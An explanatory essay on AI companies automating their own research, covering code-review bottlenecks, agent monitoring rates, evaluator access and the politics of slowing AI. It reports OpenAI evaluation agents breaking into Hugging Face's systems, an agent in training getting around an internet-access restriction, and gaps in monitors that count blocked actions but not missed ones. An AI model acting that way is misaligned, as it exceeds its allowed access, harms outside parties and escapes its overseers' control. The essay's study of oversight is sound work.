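The best evidence on what happens to human review comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed changes submitted for review, rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times.

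| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at first, there were later about 310. The number that went in without human review rose from 11 to about 99, roughly ninefold, even though reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before.

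The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without a comment. Reviewers may have been approving changes with less scrutiny, or they may have read carefully and had nothing to add. Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes.

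He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The measures would be even less informative at an AI developer. A customer will probably complain about a faulty change to a web page, but a fault in training code may show up only in the next model's behavior, and people may not connect the two.

Anthropic has run into the same bottleneck and now has Claude review every proposed change before it can merge. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Its engineers had written that code and missed those bugs, so catching them would have been an improvement on human review. The estimate is weaker evidence of how well Claude finds its own mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of serious faults will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they always miss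 the same ones. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the result is probably somewhere in between.

Some companies want to drop human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. Critics reply that humans should "own the merge button". But a person can have the authority to merge code without understanding it.

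He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. AI developers should give priority to reviewing changes that affect training rewards, evaluations and the programs that monitor agents, since mistakes there can hide later ones.

Failing to read the code is only one way people lose track of changes. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An engineer in that position could have approved each change sensibly and still not understand what the changes add up to.

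### Watching thousands of agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent took it. That month, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. A second system examined the agents' records afterwards. Each week, it flagged about 100,000 of them for more automated review and sent about 50 to people.

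People saw about one in 2,000 of the flagged records, selected according to how other programs had ranked them. This can work well if the ranking is good. But the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. To estimate that, the company would have to plant known examples of bad behaviour and count how many the monitors miss.

### An attack that the target noticed first

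In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time during the attack if it had known about it, but it didn't notice until a week after the attack had ended. It then moved to contain the agents and temporarily shut down a service it used for training, but this was too late to help Hugging Face. At a company whose agents merge code all day, a delay that long could also let many changes build on a fault.

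### Stopping one model but not the company

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. During the two-week pause, the company strengthened its test environments and monitoring. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a broader pause on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access.

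These pauses show that developers can stop training when they decide to, even when they lose a lot by stopping. A developer might still continue if it disagreed with its critics about the danger, or if a rival were about to overtake it.

A pause on one model can also shift computing power to others. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59.2% over the following week. Other models' share rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI expects computing power to move to other uses whenever new controls restrict it.

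The restriction largely worked if the system to control is Astra, but not if it is the company together with its models, because the company kept changing itself at much the same rate using different models. That may be safe, since the danger came from Astra. But a government that wanted to slow the development of AI would have to limit total computing power, or what companies may use it for.

Long-term reliance on agents could make stopping them more disruptive. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. If the company had to switch the agents off, the people who used to help researchers might be out of practice or have moved on to other work.

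Restoring an earlier model would not fix any evaluations that a faulty model had written. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as these models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

### Outside evaluators

The people who decide whether to pause these systems work for the companies that build them. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index.

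METR's review of an Anthropic risk report gives some idea of what evaluators can achieve. In May, METR (2026) examined the part on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk. The company also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Someone reading only the report would have had trouble finding all of these problems.

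For the November assessment, METR had much better access, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions affected them. The public therefore has to trust METR for much of the reasoning, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic.

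Access of this kind does not give evaluators authority. If they conclude that the next training run is too dangerous, they can report it, but the published plan gives them no power to block it. Under the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, they also can't be held responsible for the company's decision to go ahead. For their findings to stop a run, evaluators would need a veto, or the company would need to be required to take the findings to a regulator that has one.

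### Who should set the pace

In September 2026, Amodei argued in an essay that the industry should slow the growth of AI capabilities. According to a post on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), his two main reasons were that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI across the industry and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The post also describes a public statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

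The employees already have some practical power, since they could refuse to do the work, but they are asking for an authority outside the companies. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a similar position, calling for a voluntary slowdown as well as mandatory safety rules.

Others want the companies to keep the decision. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would set a safe pace for AI on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

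There are better arguments against a slowdown than Trump's. OpenAI hopes automated research will help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI, and a slowdown could delay both. Anthropic concedes that if only the careful companies slow down, the least careful may catch up and leave everyone less safe. It says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Developers would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges whether the conditions are met.

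The risk that rivals will catch up is a good reason to want an agreement that binds everyone, but a weaker reason to let each company set its own pace, since each could cite the others indefinitely as a reason not to slow down. Self-pacing also does poorly on Lazar's test of legitimacy, because outsiders would have little way to tell whether a company was using its power properly.

Amodei argues that AI, like cars, aircraft and drugs, now needs binding regulation. But a drug regulator controls what reaches patients, whereas an AI model can affect its successor before any customer uses it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview before its release, and the company's chart of code output marks the dates of internal access and release separately. A rule that took effect only at release would come too late to control this internal use. Regulators would also have to decide what a new model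 may do inside the company, for instance by requiring approval before it can change training code with less supervision than its predecessor.
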